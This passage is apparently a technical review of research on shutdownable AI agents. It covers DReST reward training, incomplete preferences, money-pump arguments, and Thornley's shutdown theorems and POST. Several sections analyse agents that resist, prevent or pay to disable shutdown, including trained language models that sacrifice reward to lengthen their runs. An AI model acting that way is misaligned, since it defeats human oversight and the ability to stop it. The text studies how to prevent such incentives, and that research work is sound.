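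If the whole prompt stays fixed and the answer is a single token, only the final random draw changes between runs, so a shifting mood can't explain why the model's answers vary.

### Training an agent to vary when it shuts down

The studies so far measured preferences that training had already produced. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) instead tried to create a lack of preference, in line with POST, using a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). Thornley and colleagues published the journal version in December 2025.

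The agent moves around a gridworld, a small grid of squares containing walls, coins and a button that delays shutdown. In the main example, the run ends after four steps, or after eight if the agent presses the button. The best coin within reach is worth 2 on a short run and 3 on a long one. The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, and in run number i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

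N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, and k is the number of lengths available. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and m is the most the agent could have collected on a run of the length it chose. Dividing by m makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one.

Multiplying the reward by a power of λ penalizes repetition. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, repeating the first run's length multiplies the second run's reward by 0.95, while switching multiplies it by 1.05. After ten long runs in a row, the multiplier would be 0.59 for another long run and 1.69 for a short one.

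The agent can't simply alternate, because it has no memory of earlier runs and can't tell which run it is in. It can vary the length only by choosing at random. If it chooses the long run with probability p, the expected multiplier in the second run is

[p² + (1 − p)²] × √λ + 2p(1 − p) / √λ,

which is highest when p is one half.

Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that, for any series of more than one run, a policy with the highest expected return must split evenly between lengths and collect the best coins on each. Over long series the formula doesn't quite favor an even split. In run i the expected multiplier is

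p × [(1 − (1 − λ)p)/√λ]^(i−1) + (1 − p) × [(1 − (1 − λ)(1 − p))/√λ]^(i−1).

With their settings of λ = 0.9 and 64 runs, this adds up to 66.9 for an agent that splits evenly and 67.6 for one that splits 30 to 70, a difference of only about 1 percent. The uneven split scores higher because the rarer length gets large bonuses when it is chosen. An algorithm that credits each choice with only the reward from its own run would still push toward an even split, since the rarer length always gets more reward.

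Two measures summarize the trained agent. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of its choice of length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that it collects, given the length it chose:

Usefulness = Σ P(L = l) × E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l),

where L is the length, C is the value of the coins collected, and the sum runs over all lengths l. An agent that always presses the button and takes the best coin scores 1 for usefulness and 0 for neutrality. An agent that moves at random might score well on neutrality, but it would miss coins, so the two measures together separate selective randomness from general clumsiness.

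### Results on new grids and language models

Thornley and colleagues trained and tested each agent on the same grid, storing its policy as a table. Carissa Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks in *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026). They trained agents with PPO and A2C, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. In a later version of the paper, they fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written scenarios and tested them on 500 scenarios about different tasks. The language models are compared with the same models before DReST training, and the other agents with agents trained on an ordinary reward for coins.

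| Agent | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, one grid | 0.199 | 0.995 | 0.936 | 0.900 |
| PPO, new grids | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B, new tasks | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new tasks | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

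The researchers had not expected DReST to raise usefulness on new grids. They suggest that choosing at random made the networks less likely to memorize the training grids. Neutrality scores on the new grids are well below 1. A score of 0.75 on every grid would mean splitting choices about 79 to 21.

For the language models, the researchers read the probability of each answer from the model instead of sampling. The neutrality scores also appear to be averages over individual scenarios. Before training, Qwen chose the long option with an average probability of 0.995. The entropy of that average is 0.045, but Qwen's neutrality was only 0.009, as would be expected if it firmly chose the long option in nearly every scenario and the short option in a few. A score of 0.998 after training therefore means that the model splits almost evenly within each scenario. If it instead settled on one length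 in each scenario, the score would be close to zero, even if that length varied between scenarios.

The later version also tested the language models on choices they had not trained on, in which they could give something up to make a longer run more likely. Training roughly halved the average probability of doing so. Qwen's was 0.62 before training and 0.30 afterward, while Llama's started at 0.42 and ended at 0.23. The share of scenarios in which this was the most likely answer fell from 59 percent to 0.6 percent for Qwen, and from 53 percent to zero for Llama. Added noise alone would have moved both averages toward one half, but Qwen's fell past it and Llama's, already below it, fell further.

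### Retraining compared with sweetening a finished agent

In one experiment, Thornley and colleagues changed the payoff for only one length, keeping one coin at a value of 1 and varying the other from 0.01 to 100. They also stopped dividing by m. Doubling the best coin for a length doubles both c and m, so the division would have canceled the change. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 while the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. An agent that picks one length 89 percent of the time has a neutrality of 0.5, so choices can still be lopsided at that level.

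The researchers trained ten new agents for every coin value, so the resulting curve shows how much inequality the training method tolerates. A sweetening test would instead take one trained agent, keep its policy fixed and offer it a better coin. The two procedures can give opposite results. An agent might ignore a new coin because its policy is already fixed, even though retraining with that coin would have changed its choices. Or training might produce an even split at every coin value, yet each trained agent might respond strongly to a value it has not seen.

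The first set of language-model experiments came closer. Each scenario offered five options, including a short run with a lower-value coin (X), a long run with the same coin (Y) and a long run with a higher-value coin (Y+). Across 1,000 scenarios, the trained model chose X 564 times, Y+ 436 times and Y never. A complete test would also have offered X and Y without Y+. If the model had sometimes chosen X and sometimes Y, its choices would have ruled out indifference, at least for an agent that doesn't err. The coin values also varied between scenarios, but the published totals don't show whether the model chose Y+ more often when its coin was worth much more than X's.

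The scenarios in the later version offered four options: a better and a worse short run (X+ and X) and a better and a worse long run (Y+ and Y). After training, the models split their probability between X+ and Y+ and gave almost none to X or Y. A two-sided sweetening test needs only two more comparisons, X+ against Y and Y+ against X, which the researchers could get by deleting options from their existing prompts. Deleting options would also show whether a model had learned to spread its choices over the two highest-scoring answers regardless of length.

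Three control experiments in the later version changed the payoffs offered to an already trained model. Qwen favored making a longer run more likely when that improved its score at every length, was close to evenly split when it left its score unchanged, and weakly avoided it when it lowered its score. Llama still tended to avoid making a longer run more likely, even when that would have improved its score.

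Qwen's results fit the theory behind POST, but they can't show whether Qwen has a preference gap. The theory predicts that when two gambles involve the same possible lengths, the agent ranks them by adding up their scores for each length. Each such gamble therefore gets a single number, so an agent with complete preferences, no interest in length and some logit noise would produce the same three results. A gap would appear only in choices between runs of different lengths, and none of these experiments raised one payoff in such a choice while holding the rest fixed.

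### A direct test

A direct test would be cheap to run on one of the trained language models:

1. Leave the trained model's parameters unchanged. Offer a short run worth 10 points and a long run worth 10 points, and record the log-odds for each wording, with the options in both orders.
2. Raise only the long run's payoff, by 1 percent, 10 percent, a factor of two and a factor of 100. Then do the same for the short run.
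3. For each new payoff, offer the improved run against the original run of the same length.
4. Calculate S for each payoff and each wording.

For example, an improvement might move the log-odds between lengths from −0.05 to −0.02, and the improved long run might have a log-odds of 6 over the original long run. S would then be 0.005, and noise could explain the result only if comparing lengths were 200 times as noisy as comparing points.

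The tester also needs models for which she knows what S should be. One could be a copy of Qwen trained to maximize points plus an entropy bonus, regardless of length. It would have complete preferences and logit noise by design, so its S should be close to 1. If its S were 0.1, the prompts would be making comparisons across lengths harder, and a low S for the DReST model would be much weaker evidence about its preferences.

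An experimenter should also use payoffs other than points. DReST rewarded the models for ignoring differences in score between runs of different lengths, so a model whose choice of length doesn't change with the points on offer might have learned only a narrow rule about points. Offering an unfamiliar kind of improvement, such as more patients treated or fewer errors left in a program, would show whether the lack of preference extends beyond points, provided the model reliably chooses that improvement when both runs have the same length.

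## Whether a randomizing agent can be money-pumped

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than it could have been. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) begins with a job candidate who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. A dean charges $20 for each exchange, and after three exchanges the candidate holds contract A again and has $60 less. The candidate's preferences require each trade. An agent with a preference gap between two options isn't required to trade one for the other, but if it picks at random when it has no preference, it may still make a series of trades that leaves it worse off.

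### Two swaps that lose the chips

Suppose a customer holds mint with chips (Y+). The shopkeeper offers her pistachio (X) in exchange and, if she accepts, offers her plain mint (Y) for the pistachio. Assume that she remembers no earlier offers, doesn't look ahead, treats each offer as a simple choice between two flavors, and splits evenly between pistachio and plain mint. The probability that she ends up with plain mint is then

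P(X,Y+) × P(Y,X).

If she has a preference gap and splits evenly between pistachio and mint with chips, she ends with plain mint with probability 1/2 × 1/2, or one quarter. If she is a logit agent and the chips are worth a tenth of her temperature, she gives up the chips 47.5 percent of the time and ends with plain mint 23.8 percent of the time. If she is exactly indifferent between pistachio and plain mint and never errs, she never gives up the chips.

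The table adds worked calculations, not experimental results, for the other rival explanations. The calculations for pair-specific noise use the figures from the earlier moderate-utility example. The customer with a threshold can tell the two kinds of mint apart but can't tell pistachio from either.

| Agent | Swaps Y+ for X | Then swaps X for Y | Ends with Y | Swaps Y+ for Y if offered directly |
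|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact indifference | 0% | Not reached | 0% | 0% |
| Logit noise, ε/τ = 0.1 | 47.5% | 50% | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Pair-specific noise | 48.8% | 50% | 24.4% | 0.7% |
| Discrimination threshold | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Crowd with fixed tastes | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preference gap | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

The final outcomes barely separate logit noise from a gap, and a tester would need about 9,300 runs to tell 23.8 percent from 25 percent with the usual error rates. Directly offering to swap the customer's mint with chips for plain mint works far better, because the customer with a gap always refuses, while the logit customer has a 99.8 percent chance of accepting at least once in ten offers. A larger sweetener would also help. With chips worth five times the temperature, the logit customer ends with plain mint 0.3 percent of the time, while the customer with a gap still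 does a quarter of the time, provided the gap is wide enough.

In single choices, the crowd of half pistachio lovers and half mint lovers looks just like a customer with a gap in her preferences. But anyone in the crowd who gives up mint with chips for pistachio is a pistachio lover, so she then refuses to trade the pistachio for plain mint. The shop can therefore detect fixed tastes without recording names, as long as the same person receives both offers. A customer whose mood changes between the two offers can still lose her chips.

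### Charging a fee for each swap

Now let pistachio and plain mint be equally good for a logit agent, and let the shopkeeper charge a fee f, measured in units of utility, for swapping one for the other. Swapping is worse than refusing by f, so the agent swaps with probability 1/(1 + exp(f/τ)). Its average loss per offer is

L(f) = f / (1 + exp(f/τ)).

The most damaging fee maximizes L/τ = x/(1 + eˣ), where x = f/τ. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 + eˣ = xeˣ, or eˣ = 1/(x − 1), so x ≈ 1.278. Then 1 + eˣ = x/(x − 1), so L/τ = x − 1 ≈ 0.278. The shopkeeper therefore can't take more than about 0.28τ per offer on average, whatever fee he sets. At the most damaging fee, the agent pays about 22 percent of the time.

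The limit applies to each offer, so a thousand offers can still cost the agent 278τ. With pair-specific noise, the noise scale between the two flavors replaces τ, assuming the fee doesn't change that scale. A scale of 20 would allow an average loss of 5.6 per offer. An indifferent agent that never errs refuses every positive fee.

An agent with a global gap between the flavors has no such limit. If no amount of money settles the choice and the agent has no memory, it accepts any fee f half the time and pays f/2 on average. The shopkeeper can keep raising the fee until the agent runs out of money.

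A local gap caps each payment. If a fee of f lowers both scores by f, the agent that scores pistachio at (3, 1) and mint at (1, 3) ends up with (1 − f, 3 − f) after swapping pistachio for mint. The second score is above pistachio's only if f is less than 2, the width of the gap, so the agent refuses any fee of 2 or more. But it can pay again at the next offer. If the fee lowers only the second score, the cap applies in only one direction. The agent pays less than 2 to move from pistachio to mint, but might pay any fee to move from mint to pistachio, because pistachio is always better on the first score.

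Whether these payments count as losses depends on the agent. If an agent with a gap pays a fee to swap pistachio for mint, it doesn't end up with anything it likes less. It has clearly lost only after it pays to swap back, when it holds pistachio again and is two fees poorer. The logit agent loses utility on every paid swap, but if it receives an entropy bonus for each decision, the bonus can exceed the loss. At the most damaging fee, the bonus is 0.524τ per offer and the average loss is 0.278τ. That agent gains from the shopkeeper's offers by its own objective, though a developer who wanted it to conserve money would still count the fees as losses.

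### A money pump for an agent that looks ahead

The customer in these examples is shortsighted, and philosophers usually set a stricter test. Gustafsson requires a money-pump argument to show that an otherwise rational agent would pay for something it could have kept for free even if it knew the whole series of offers in advance. He calls the two-swap sequence the Single-Souring Money Pump and considers it a poor way to exploit anyone, since the customer may stop at pistachio, in which case the shopkeeper has only exchanged one flavor for another. He also argues that a rational customer would refuse the first swap, because accepting it can't lead to anything she prefers to mint with chips and might lead to plain mint.

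His Precaution Money Pump turns this caution against her. Suppose that she holds mint with two toppings, has a preference gap between every kind of mint and every kind of pistachio, and knows that she faces up to four choices:

1. Take mint with one topping, or go on.
2. Take plain mint, or go on.
3. Take pistachio with honey, or go on.
4. Keep the mint with two toppings, or take plain pistachio.

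She reasons backward. At the fourth choice, she might choose either option. At the third, going on risks plain pistachio and can't lead to anything she prefers to pistachio with honey, so she would take the honey. The second choice is therefore really between plain mint and pistachio with honey, and she might do either. At the first choice, going on risks plain mint and can't lead to anything she prefers to mint with one topping. So she takes the mint with one topping, although she could have kept both toppings by going on three times and then keeping what she had.

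The argument needs a gap that survives small changes to either flavor, which the two-sided sweetening test checks for. Redescribing the gap as an intransitive tie, which Ribeiro noted is always possible, doesn't protect the agent from the pump. Gustafsson points out that the same pump works against an agent that claims to be indifferent between two options and stays indifferent when one gets slightly worse.

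### Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down

Thornley replies that an agent can keep its incomplete preferences and avoid such pumps through resolute choice, an idea from the philosopher Edward McClennen in which the agent makes a plan and sticks to it. The customer with two toppings could plan to go on three times and keep her mint, then follow that plan.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley suggested a simpler policy that needs no plan, which is never to settle on an option that the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. Once the customer has given up mint with chips for pistachio, she refuses plain mint, so she ends up with mint with chips half the time and pistachio half the time. The policy also stops repeated fees, because swapping back to pistachio would leave her with the flavor she gave up and less money. It doesn't stop her from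 paying one very large fee if the gap is global, since she doesn't rank mint and no money below pistachio and all her money.

Looking back protects what she has but doesn't help her gain anything. Suppose she has plain mint, and the shopkeeper will offer to swap it for pistachio, then the pistachio for mint with chips. If she trades only for things she prefers, she refuses the pistachio and never reaches the chips. Thornley's Caprice Rule, from his discussion of incomplete preferences, covers this case too. An agent following it rules out any series of trades if another available series leads to something it prefers, and picks arbitrarily among the rest. In the Precaution Money Pump, the rule excludes mint with one topping at the first choice because mint with two toppings is still available. The customer ends with either mint with two toppings or pistachio with honey.

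### Whether the past should matter

Gustafsson rejects this kind of reply. He holds that only preferences between options that are still available should guide a choice, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability. When the customer holds pistachio and the shopkeeper offers plain mint, the mint with chips is no longer available, and losing it is a sunk cost. If she had never held it, she might have taken the plain mint, and Gustafsson sees no reason why having held it should make a difference now.

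One could answer that "plain mint when I could have had chips" is a worse outcome than plain mint alone. He responds that if agents may divide outcomes this finely, any sequence of choices can be made to look rational. He also argues that it is irrational to follow a plan against one's own preference at the moment of choice. That criticism has force against resolute agents with cyclic preferences, but not against the ice cream customer. She doesn't prefer plain mint to pistachio, so refusing plain mint doesn't go against her preferences, and only the sunk-cost objection applies to her.

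Thornley thinks the dispute matters little for the design of artificial agents. Even if it is irrational to let the past affect a choice, engineers only need to know whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and clearly one can. His earlier post, *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes the claim that rationality requires agents to satisfy some axiom from the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. Money-pump arguments for the first claim rely on substantive assumptions, such as Decision-Tree Separability, and a trained agent needn't conform to them.

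This is a good answer to an argument about rationality, but it leaves open whether an agent can be trained to follow the policy reliably, including in series of trades unlike any it met in training. The DReST experiments included no series of trades, so they don't show whether agents trained to choose randomly between lengths would also learn to refuse the second swap.

### The claim that incomplete preferences waste opportunities

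In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue from incentives rather than from what rationality requires. In their example, John and David order pizza together, and each can veto a change of topping. John's utilities are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy. David's are 3 for anchovy, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

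A simplified version shows how the vetoes leave both John and David worse off. Suppose that on half of all evenings they start with mushroom and can only change to anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and can only change to pepperoni. John vetoes the first change and David vetoes the second, so John's average utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they sign a contract giving up both vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and their averages rise to 2 and 2.5. The contract in effect replaces mushroom with pepperoni, and it gives the pair a complete ranking of pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom.

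The frequencies won't always balance so neatly. If three evenings in four started with anchovy, giving up his veto would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. If David gave up his veto with a probability of one third, the pair would eat anchovy as often as before and pepperoni instead of mushroom on the remaining quarter of evenings. They conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them, and that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximizing a utility function. (A dominated strategy is one that the agent could replace with another that it prefers.)

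Thornley objected in the comments that John and David are shortsighted when they trade but farsighted when they sign the contract. An agent that followed the Caprice Rule would look ahead in both cases and need no contract. It may miss a better series of trades that it doesn't know about, but a loss it doesn't know about gives it no reason to change its preferences. He compared this with failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

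Wentworth answered that agents often look ahead without knowing which trades they will be offered, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley responded by treating uncertain offers as lotteries. Suppose taking pistachio has a 50 percent chance of leading to an offer of mint with chips, which the agent would accept with probability p. Taking pistachio then amounts to a lottery with a p/2 chance of mint with chips and pistachio otherwise. The agent can compare this lottery with what it has now.

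He also gave a case in which completing the preferences gains nothing. In ice cream terms, suppose a shortsighted customer chooses mint with probability p and pistachio otherwise. On half her visits, choosing pistachio leads to a better mint, and on the other half, choosing mint leads to a better pistachio. She misses the better option with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is, so settling on one flavor in advance doesn't help her. Settling would help if one kind of visit were more common, so Wentworth and Lorell's argument depends on which trades the agent is likely to meet.

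### Theorems on invulnerable agents

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a general proof that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss, or misses a sure gain, through an arbitrary choice. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable when it chooses and follows any of them that no other such plan strictly dominated earlier. The earlier comparison only breaks ties among acceptable plans, so the agent never has to act against a preference.

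The theorems require that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. They cover agents that plan without predicting whether they will follow their plans, and agents that reason backward from their own predicted choices. For the first kind, the proof under uncertainty also assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterward, but backward reasoning makes that assumption unnecessary. Resolute agents are the easiest case, since they never carry out a plan that looked worse than another at the start.

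According to Petersen, Wentworth and Lorell's argument fails because they assume an agent that looks only at the next step and keeps a default option unless it prefers something else. His theorems refute the general claim that an agent needs complete preferences to avoid domination, but they don't answer Gustafsson, because Dynamic Strong Maximality makes choices depend on options that are no longer available.

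### Trammelling

Even if such a rule prevents losses, it may do so by making the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling, meaning that repeated choice shrinks the set of options the agent is willing to pick. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* suggested that under the Caprice Rule, each arbitrary choice adds a preference, so the agent completes its preferences as choices arise instead of all at once. Thornley agreed that this happens, but thought it might take a very long time or never finish, depending on the options the agent faced.

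The pizza example shows why the worry is serious. With mushroom and anchovy equally common at the start, John and David have four plans, and refusing both changes is worse for both of them than accepting both. That leaves three:

- They accept both changes, as if they ranked pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.
- They change from mushroom to anchovy and keep anchovy when they have it, as if they ranked anchovy first.
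- They keep mushroom, and change from anchovy to pepperoni, as if they ranked anchovy last.

A complete ranking could produce any of these plans. Wentworth criticized Petersen's rule on these grounds in the comments, arguing that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences. On this view, the rule moves all the trammelling to the first moment, and what an agent actually does matters more for controlling it than what it might have done.

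Petersen replies that following through on a choice doesn't by itself reveal a preference. If a mule can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, it might set off toward the hay one day and the water another. An onlooker can predict where it will arrive once it sets off, but no single complete ranking accounts for everything it might do. One could describe the hay and the water as tied, but a sweetening test would show otherwise.

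Both are right about different observations. Restarting the agent many times shows that it chooses at random, but one long run may show nothing that a complete ranking couldn't explain.

Petersen also gives a limit on how far trammelling can go when the agent discovers choices it hadn't known about. Trammelling happens only if those choices bring new outcomes. The agent may then have to refuse some options that it has no preference against, but it can always pick arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are comparability classes. These are groups of options that the agent ranks against each other but never against options in other groups. In the ice cream example with a global gap, the customer could still pick either the best mint or the best pistachio, however many offers they had met.

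The proof assumes that the tree has no chance events and that comparability is transitive, so that if the agent can rank A against B and B against C, it can rank A against C. Local gaps break the second assumption. For example, Thornley ranks both pistachio and mint above mint with raisins, but he can't rank pistachio against mint. The guarantee therefore covers global gaps like those POST would create between trajectories of different lengths, but not most of the gaps that people seem to have.

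### Sweetening tests on an agent with memory

A protected agent also complicates the sweetening test. It refuses anything worse than an option it has turned down, so its choices in one trial can affect its choices in later ones. Offering the same pairs repeatedly can therefore be a problem even if the agent doesn't get tired or change its mood.

Suppose a customer has a gap, and a tester runs the whole two-sided test on her in one episode, meaning a series of choices that she remembers and treats as leading to one final outcome. The tester offers her pistachio with honey (X+) or plain mint ten times, and she picks at random with even odds. The chance that she turns down the honey at least once is 1,023 in 1,024. The tester then offers her mint with chips or plain pistachio. She takes the mint with chips every time, because plain pistachio is worse than the pistachio with honey she turned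 down earlier. The chips seem to have settled the choice, so the tester wrongly reports that she has no gap.

A single earlier trial can distort the result. If the customer first chooses between mint with chips and pistachio, and then between plain mint and pistachio, she takes pistachio in the second trial 75 percent of the time. Half the time she has already turned down mint with chips, so she must refuse plain mint. Otherwise she is equally likely to choose either flavor. If the order of the trials is reversed, she chooses each option half the time in both trials.

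The tester should therefore run each trial in a fresh episode, which for a language model means a new conversation with no record of earlier offers. The agent must also believe that nothing follows the trial. A farsighted customer who expects that taking pistachio will lead to an offer of mint with chips takes pistachio over plain mint every time, even with no history.

Fresh episodes can reveal an agent's gap but not whether the agent is protected, so the tester needs a second measurement. She can compare how often the agent swaps pistachio for plain mint in a fresh episode and just after giving up mint with chips. For a logit agent or an unprotected agent with a gap, the rate is 50 percent in both cases. For a protected agent, it falls from 50 percent to zero. Ten refusals in a row after giving up mint with chips would be good evidence of protection, since the chance of an unprotected agent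 refusing all ten times is about one in a thousand.

Under the behavioral definition, the protected customer lacks a preference between pistachio and plain mint before she gives up the chips, but prefers pistachio afterward. A report on her preferences therefore has to include what she had already been offered.

### Why memory doesn't protect a noisy agent

The policy gives an agent with a gap in its preferences a rule for choosing where it had none. The logit agent already has such a rule, because it ranks mint with chips above plain mint, yet it still takes plain mint 47.5 percent of the time. Remembering the chips adds no information about plain mint that its utilities don't already include.

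A logit agent would also follow the policy noisily. Suppose breaking the policy lowers the agent's utility by k. After giving up the chips for pistachio, the agent accepts plain mint with probability 1/(1 + exp(k/τ)), where τ is the temperature. That is 47.5 percent if k is a tenth of the temperature and 0.7 percent if k is five times the temperature. A strong enough penalty reduces the losses, but so would a lower temperature, which requires no memory.

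A developer could instead write a filter that removes forbidden options before the agent samples. For an agent with a gap, the filter would leave the random choice between mint and pistachio intact. But a logit agent ranks every pair that isn't exactly tied, so a filter that barred anything worse than what the agent held or had given up would settle nearly all its choices and remove the noise. The filter would also need accurate values for the agent's utilities, which a tester who sees only choices can't obtain.

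Setting a language model's sampling temperature to zero also stops a logit agent from paying fees, but it can make a model with a preference gap easier to exploit. Such a model's scores for mint and pistachio will differ slightly by accident, and at temperature zero those differences decide every choice. If the model scores pistachio above mint with chips, and plain mint above pistachio, both swaps succeed every time. This happens on a quarter of prompts if the two differences are independent and equally likely to go either way. The average loss is the same as before, but an exploiter who finds one of those prompts can use it repeatedly.

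## Whether a randomizing agent resists shutdown

A preference gap might be useful in an artificial agent that can interfere with its own off switch, because an agent with no preference about when it shuts down may have no reason to interfere. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for utility functions that would make an agent shut down safely when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. According to Thornley's summary, they proved that expected utility maximizers often have a reason to do one or the other. Thornley then proved similar theorems that don't assume expected utility.

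### The shutdown theorems

In Thornley's First Theorem, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change the probability of a press and nothing else. If the agent prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers what happens after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. The theorem has six premises:

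- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It looks at least one step ahead and predicts its own later choices.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
- Moving probability between outcomes that it finds equally good makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A to a higher chance of B.

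The last premise does most of the work, since tampering moves probability from one outcome to the other.

This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about shutdown. The Second Theorem limits how often an agent with complete preferences can lack such a preference. If that agent prefers neither a short trajectory nor a long one, it must find them exactly equally good. Any improvement to either one then breaks the tie, as with the ice cream flavors.

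Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it always prefers more facts when shutdown comes at the same time. It could discover from zero to five facts in either a short or a long trajectory, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. Each short trajectory can tie with at most one long trajectory, so at most six pairs can be ties, and the agent has a preference about shutdown in at least 30.

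Tampering in practice usually requires an agent to give something up. The Third Theorem shows that even a slightly patient agent with complete preferences will sometimes do so. Suppose an agent is indifferent between earning 5 now and then shutting down, and earning 5 now and 1 later. If it is patient enough to prefer earning 4 now and 3 later to earning 5 now and 1 later, it must also prefer 4 now and 3 later to earning 5 now and then shutting down, so it would give up 1 now to stay on. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

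Stuart Armstrong proposed restoring the tie whenever it breaks, by adding a correcting term to the agent's utility that always makes pressing the button and not pressing it equally good. This violates the first premise. Thornley objects that such an agent acts as if it were certain that nobody will shut it down, so it has no incentive to keep the button working. It would also make long-term investments that shutdown will almost certainly cut short.

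### A certain short run against a certain long one

Thornley's own proposal, POST, drops completeness. The fact-finding agent keeps its preferences among trajectories of equal length, but it has a preference gap between the trajectories in each of the 36 pairs of a short and a long one. However many extra facts one trajectory in such a pair offers, the agent still prefers neither.

This agent may pay to disable the shutdown button. Suppose it has to choose between two certain outcomes. It can keep $10 and shut down after one step, or spend $9 on disabling the button and run for two steps. The trajectories have different lengths, so it has no preference between them. On the behavioral definition, that means it chooses at random, and if it splits evenly, it pays to avoid shutdown half the time. The same is true at any price, just as a customer with a global gap may pay any fee to swap flavors.

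Thornley replies that a competent agent will never face this choice outside training, because whatever it does, it will give every possible shutdown time at least a small probability. If it gave one a probability of zero and updated its beliefs in the standard way, no evidence could raise that probability again. It would also accept a bet that cost it everything if shutdown came at that time and paid nothing otherwise.

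A deployed agent therefore chooses between lotteries, or probability distributions over trajectories. Thornley calls two lotteries "same-length" if they give some chance to the same set of lengths, even if the chances are very different. A 99 percent chance of early shutdown and a 1 percent chance of early shutdown are same-length lotteries if both leave some chance of running longer. POST allows the agent to have preferences between them, so it needn't choose at random. Whether it will reliably choose the lottery in which it doesn't interfere with the shutdown button depends on further conditions.

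### From POST to Neutrality+

POST covers only trajectories that are certain to occur, so the first step is to extend it to lotteries. Thornley wants the agent to have preferences only between same-length lotteries. If two lotteries have no lengths in common, POST and a condition called Negative Dominance together imply that the agent has no preference between them. Under Negative Dominance, an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

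Lotteries that share only some of their lengths are a harder case. Thornley shows that an agent would have circular preferences if it preferred any lottery that gives a better result in most cases and a result of a different length in the rest, though such a preference might seem reasonable. The three cases in the table are equally likely, and each entry gives the money earned and the length of the run.

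| Lottery | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

In two of the three cases, A gives a better result than B at the same length, and in the third their lengths differ. The same is true of B against C, and so on around to F against A. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences contain no cycles, and that if it had any preference between lotteries that share only some of their lengths, it would have one wherever the better result is likely enough and no result is worse. Longer circles of lotteries cover stricter standards of "likely enough". Together these assumptions rule out all preferences between lotteries that share only some of their lengths.

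The second step is about paying to change probabilities. Thornley imagines an ice cream shop that gives away a cone, with a wheel deciding the flavor. For a dollar, the server will bias the wheel. A customer who has no preference between any of the flavors won't pay, whether she is indifferent between them or her preferences are incomplete. Thornley expects competent agents to follow this rule, which he calls If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Applied to shutdown times, it gives **Neutrality**, which says that if one same-length lottery is at least as good as another given each length, and better given some length, the agent always takes the first.

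Neutrality doesn't cover cases where one option is better for short runs and the other is better for long runs. For those, Thornley derives **Neutrality+**. The agent needs a standard expected utility function for each length, and a common scale for comparing gains at different lengths. For example, a developer could train it to be indifferent between two even gambles, one that earns $1 on a short run and nothing on a long run, and one that earns nothing on a short run and $1 on a long run. With transitivity and a weak independence condition, an agent choosing between same-length lotteries then takes the one with the larger total

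Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ),

where Xᵢ is what lottery X gives if the run has length i. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear.

To prove this, Thornley starts with a lottery X that has a larger total than Y but is worse than Y at some length. He replaces X with a slightly worse lottery that gives each length an equal chance and still has a larger total than Y. He then moves utility from one length to another, in steps that leave the agent indifferent, until the resulting lottery is at least as good as Y at every length and better at one. Neutrality implies that the agent prefers this lottery to Y, and transitivity then implies that it prefers X to Y.

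Resisting shutdown normally uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. If this makes some way of allowing shutdown at least as good as resisting at every trajectory length, and better at one or more, an agent that satisfies Neutrality will prefer it. The agent then won't resist, provided it never chooses an option when it prefers another available one.

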